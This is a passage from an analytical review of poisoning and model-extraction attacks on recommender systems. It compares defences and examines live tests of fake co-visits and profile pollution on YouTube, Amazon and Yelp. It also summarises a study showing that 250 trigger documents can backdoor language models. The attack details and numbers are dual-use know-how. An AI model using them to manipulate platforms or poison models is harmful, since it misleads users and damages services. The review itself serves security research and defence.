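The table compares the main defences. Much of the last column is inference, because researchers have usually tested each defence against only one of the two threats.

| Defence | Against poisoning | Against copying |
|---|---|---|
| Finding fake accounts | Helps, but misses many | Helps if the copier needs many accounts |
| Adversarial training | Modest help | No clear reason to help |
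| PORE | Limits damage from a few fake users, but not promotion | No clear reason to help |
| Query limits | Help only if the attacker uses the outputs | Slow it down |
| Shorter lists | Help only if the attacker uses the outputs | Make each query less useful |
| GRO | Untested | Makes the copy less accurate |
| Watermarking | None | Helps prove a theft |

Making accounts harder to create seems most likely to help against both poisoning and model extraction. Poisoners need accounts to add false data, and attackers copying a model need them if the platform limits queries per account. Keeping users' histories private should also help, because poisoners use them to choose filler items for fake profiles, and copiers use them to improve their copies. However, Yue and colleagues copied and poisoned recommenders without any users' histories.

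Query limits are much less effective against poisoning, since many attacks never query the recommender and AlignPoison needs few queries. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the MicroLens video data, AlignPoison's advantage over random prefixes with 50 queries was about 80% of its advantage with unlimited queries. A limit strict enough to stop AlignPoison would also affect ordinary customers.

GRO may not protect against poisoning planned on a copy either. Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured how well the copies recommended, but not how closely they agreed with the original, and they did not test any later attack. Yue and colleagues' poisoning did not need a faithful copy, so a somewhat worse one might still be good enough. GRO seems more likely to help against profile pollution, which does need a faithful copy.

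Some defences may work against each other. Query limits encourage an attacker who is extracting the model to spread queries over more accounts. If the site trains on every click, each of these accounts adds false data and is less conspicuous than a single account making all the queries.

PORE could conceivably make a recommender easier to copy, because voting among thousands of recommenders averages out many chance details of training, and the smoother result may be simpler to imitate. GRO might help a poisoner, because it raises items that the student scores low, which often include the items attackers promote. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

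Defences against model extraction and poisoning conflict most clearly over how often to retrain. Frequent retraining makes a stolen copy go out of date sooner, but it also gives the platform less time to find fake ratings before they affect the model.

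## From benchmark experiments to live platforms

In most poisoning benchmarks, researchers add fake users to a fixed table of ratings, retrain the recommender once and count how many people would see the target item. A live platform keeps retraining, and each new model also learns from how real customers reacted to the previous one's recommendations. The promoted item may sink again if customers ignore it, or keep rising after the fake accounts stop if they click on it. Researchers can't tell which is more likely from a single round of training.

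Live platforms are also far larger than the datasets used in experiments. Even the Steam data that Yue and colleagues used has only 334,542 users. Big services tend to recommend in stages, with one model picking a few hundred candidates and another ranking them, while most published attacks target a single model. These services also use signals that are harder to fake than ratings and clicks, such as how long someone watched a video.

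Mao and colleagues, whose attack needs unusually few accounts, warn that their results are not direct evidence about industrial platforms. A real attacker would also have to pay for the accounts, make the timing of their actions look natural, and get past systems that look for bots and fraud rings.

### Percentage or number of fake users?

Researchers nearly always report attack size as a percentage of genuine users, which makes large platforms look safe. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* calls the usual 1% a considerable expense and more than a realistic attacker is likely to control.

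In experiments on language models, the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, so that the models would produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

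This probably doesn't carry over to ordinary item promotion. The trigger phrase presumably appears almost nowhere in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't teach the model a competing response. But a target item has to outrank other items on each person's list, and genuine users keep adding support for those other items.

The number of fake users an attacker needs depends on how a platform grows. In the three-item random-walk catalogue, user 1 has rated A, user 2 has rated A and B, and two fake users who rate A and T are enough to get T recommended to user 1. If there are 1,000 copies of each genuine user and still only three items, T's score divided by B's equals the number of fake users divided by the number of copies of user 2, so the percentage of fake users matters and the attacker needs 1,001 of them.

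Suppose instead that the platform grows by adding 1,000 separate groups of people, each with its own items. Two fake users can still get T recommended to user 1, but they reach nobody in the new groups, so the share of the platform that sees T becomes tiny. In this case, reaching user 1 depends on the number of fake users. Real platforms grow in both ways. A fixed number of fake users can therefore probably keep reaching a niche audience, but reaching a fixed share of all users takes more and more of them.

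The best evidence from near production scale comes from a model that the music service Deezer had deployed to all its users. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) retrained this model offline on 980,000 Spotify playlists. The "attackers" were fans who each added the same song to a playlist they already owned. When fans placed the song straight after the rarest track in about 200 playlists (0.02%), the model recommended it for about 0.46% of test playlists. Placing it at random had no effect. With about 2,000 playlists, the model recommended the song for 2.1% of test playlists when it followed the rarest track and 0.9% when it was placed at random.

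The method works because nearly half of the tracks in the data appear in only one playlist. Placing a song after such a track just once can outweigh everything else the model has learned about what should follow that track. The fans need to know which tracks are rare, but a group of 1% still achieved more than 85% of the full effect using play counts scraped from Spotify's website years after the playlists were made.

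Mao and colleagues' results look less impressive when converted to numbers of people. On the Amazon book data, their 0.05% attack used five fake users and their 0.1% attack used ten. The main hit ratios are all multiples of about 0.095%, which would fit a target group of roughly 1,050 readers. If that is right, five fake users got the book recommended to four people, and ten got it recommended to 12. On MovieLens-1M, the smaller attack used one fake user, and the hit ratio for one system rose from 5.8% to 6.2%. But the two figures for that system without an attack, 5.4% and 5.8%, differ by just as much, so the rise could easily be noise.

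There is also a theoretical argument for percentages. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved that for one class of recommenders

distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln(1 / (1 − r))

where r is the manipulated fraction of the data and n is the number of products the user has already rated. If a system that predicts yes-or-no ratings is right 80% of the time and a tenth of its data is false, it can stay above 75% by asking each new user for 21 ratings first. The class excludes nearest-neighbour systems. More importantly, the bound covers the average over all the products a user rates, and Yan and Van Roy say that it guarantees nothing about any particular one. A seller with one product to promote could succeed while the average hardly moved.

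Nobody appears to have repeated Souly and colleagues' test on a recommender, keeping the number of fake users fixed while adding genuine ones. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) studied dataset size and found that attacks did less harm on smaller and denser datasets. But those attacks altered the model's parameters directly, so the results are little evidence of how many fake accounts a growing platform can withstand.

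### Polluting profiles at YouTube, Google and Amazon

A few researchers have tested attacks on real services. Profile pollution changes one person's recommendations without retraining the recommender. In the best-known test of this attack, *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues used a web page that forged requests from its visitors' browsers, adding false views and searches to the visitors' histories.

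On YouTube, researchers promoted videos from 100 popular channels to new accounts with no history. When they then opened 114 other videos, the promoted videos filled both personal recommendation slots beside each one. They also successfully promoted a brand-new video after volunteers had watched it together with another video fewer than 70 times.

Real accounts were harder to influence. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside all three of the videos they chose to watch. Longer histories seemed to protect accounts somewhat, though the attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time on one account with almost 3,500 past views.

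Amazon kept a visitor's recent views and searches in the browser, so a single forged visit could change the home page. The attack got about 78% of bestsellers onto the home page. It did worse with obscure products, which had few links to other products, and it almost always failed with gift cards, perhaps because Amazon favoured its own gift cards.

Google's search results were more resistant. The researchers tried to raise the ranking of pages by adding related searches to a user's history. Of 846 pages ranked second to tenth, 371 moved up, but the effect lasted at most ten minutes or four searches. A longer-lasting version moved up only 17% of the pages already in the top ten, and it brought fewer than 1% of those on the second and third pages of results onto the first.

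The attacks depended on all three services accepting requests from other websites as genuine behaviour. A site can prevent this by requiring each request to carry a token that the site issued. Xing and colleagues point out that the services had a reason not to do this, since they also wanted to learn from what people did elsewhere on the web. The researchers call their attacks fragile and easy to defend against, so the results show how the services worked in 2013 and probably not how they work now.

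### Fake co-visits

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked the shared data instead, which makes theirs the closest live test of poisoning. They targeted lists of the "people who viewed this also viewed" kind. Such a system counts how often people visit two items in the same session, and scores the pair by

s(i,j) = w(i,j) / f(w(i), w(j))

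where w(i,j) is the number of shared visits and w(i) and w(j) are the total visits to each item. YouTube had published a version in which f multiplies the two totals. Amazon's version takes the square root of that product.

Suppose the last video on a list has 10,000 views, 100 of them shared with the video being watched. Under YouTube's formula, its rank depends on 100/10,000, or 1%. A target video with 900 views and no shared ones needs only ten fake co-visits to overtake it, because 10/910 is 1.1%. Under the square-root formula, it would need 31. The calculation doesn't depend on how many users the platform has, because the attacker competes only with the items on one list. This is why an attack from a single computer could affect a service as large as YouTube.

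Yang and colleagues ran the attack for three weeks on each of five services, trying to promote 20 items and demote 20 others. Every 12 hours they checked the recommendation lists and changed their plan, which attackers in most benchmarks cannot do. On YouTube they made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours. On average, a promoted video entered the lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. Those were mostly past views, so the figure does not measure how many people saw the promoted video recommended or watched it.

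Demotion also worked, but it needed more fake visits, which supports the earlier suspicion that demoting an item is harder than promoting one.

| Service | What made the attack possible | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | It counted scripted views and published view totals | Popular videos needed more fake co-visits |
| eBay | It counted page views from ten fake accounts | It gave visitors without accounts little weight and hid view totals |
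| Amazon | It used page views for products that few people had bought | It switched to purchases once a product sold more |
| Yelp | It seemed to link restaurants that people viewed together | Lists had three places, and both restaurants had to be in the same city |
| LinkedIn | It seemed to link profiles that people viewed together | Accounts required detailed personal information |

On Yelp, a promoted restaurant still entered more than 20 recommendation lists on average, and on LinkedIn, a promoted profile entered about 15. Some positions on Yelp's lists never changed, possibly because businesses had paid for them.

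None of the five services used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from scripts. Yang and colleagues suggest that services add them, give more weight to registered users, and publish rough view totals instead of exact ones. In their simulations, rounding the totals to the nearest 2,000 or so cut the attack's effect by about 40%.

These results are also old. When Yang and colleagues published their paper, Google had already described a neural recommender for YouTube, and they did not know whether their attack would work on it. By 2024, according to Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, most large platforms had moved to deep-learning systems that consider the order of items, at least for continuing playlists.

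Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, studied another way to obtain the false visits. Someone who controls a public Wi-Fi network can alter unencrypted web pages so that visitors' browsers secretly open chosen items. The researchers tried promoting items this way on YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shop Taobao and a Chinese app store, and describe it as feasible and "sometimes effective". The method needs real people to load unencrypted pages, so it depends on other websites as well as on the recommender.

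### Manipulation outside the laboratory

People have also manipulated live recommenders for their own reasons. Yan and Van Roy mention an early case in which someone got Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people looking at a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide. The motive may not have been commercial.

Taobao has faced a more organised version, known as "Ride Item's Coattails". Groups of paid workers click on both a popular product and a poor one, so that the recommender links the two and shows the poor one to people interested in the popular one. This is essentially the fake co-visit attack with human labour. *Large Scale Fake Click Detection for E-commerce Recommendation Systems* (2021) reports such clicks in real shopping data. The clicks show that people try the attack, but not how many customers then see the product.

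The same caution applies even more to bought views, followers and reviews. Xing and colleagues found sellers offering 40,000 YouTube views for $15 and 10,000 subscribers for $30. Such purchases raise the displayed counts, but they could make recommendations either more or less likely. In the example above, ten fake co-visits put a video with 900 views onto a list. If its owner then bought 40,000 ordinary views, its ratio would fall from 1.1% to 0.02% and it would drop off the list. Bought views could also help, for instance by lifting a new video over YouTube's minimum popularity for recommendation. A count of fake engagement is therefore poor evidence of successful poisoning unless someone has also checked the recommendation lists.

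Baumann and Mendler-Dünner looked for signs of coordinated song placement in playlists that Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017. They found no songs with the unusually high ratio of recommendations to appearances that their method produces, which suggests that fans and promoters were not using it then.

### Could anyone copy a live recommender?

In the extraction studies by Yue and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues and their successors, the researchers copied only models they had trained themselves, not recommenders that companies were running.

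Real services are harder to query for recommendations than the experiments suggest, because their interfaces limit what an attacker can see. The recommendation lists shown beside an item are often public, and Yang and colleagues collected them for roughly 100,000 YouTube videos. But these lists show only what the service recommends alongside a given item. To learn what it would recommend to someone with a particular history, an attacker usually needs an account that has built up that history.

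Recommendation lists on live platforms are also short. Yue and colleagues' attacker received 100 items at a time, while the lists that Yang and colleagues attacked had about 20 items on YouTube, five on eBay, four on Amazon and three on Yelp. An attacker who learns by comparing neighbouring items would need 33 four-item lists to get as many comparisons as one 100-item list provides.

Limits on request speed do not necessarily prevent extraction. Many services forbid automated collection in their terms, but they can enforce this only after noticing a breach. Xing and colleagues could send Google about 50 searches a minute before it treated them as scraping. At that rate, a million requests, roughly what Yue and colleagues used to copy a MovieLens recommender, would take two weeks. At Yang and colleagues' rate of 2,400 pairs of page views every 12 hours, they would take more than three months,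 or over nine years with four-item lists. An attacker could divide the work among many accounts if the service did not connect them.

Limits on an API may not help much if the website shows the same information. Spotify did not provide play counts through its API, but it displayed them in the browser, where Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's scraper collected them.

The Wi-Fi study came closest to copying a live system. Before attacking, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on public data from the four services to predict whether one item would appear on another's recommendation list. The classifiers were nearly always accurate, but the test was easy because half of the pairs were real recommendations and the other half were items picked at random. The most useful input was the number of recommendations the two items already shared, which the researchers had to read off the service's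 own lists. Because the classifiers need the service's recommendations as input, they can help a seller guess which items to link to, but they can't replace the recommender.
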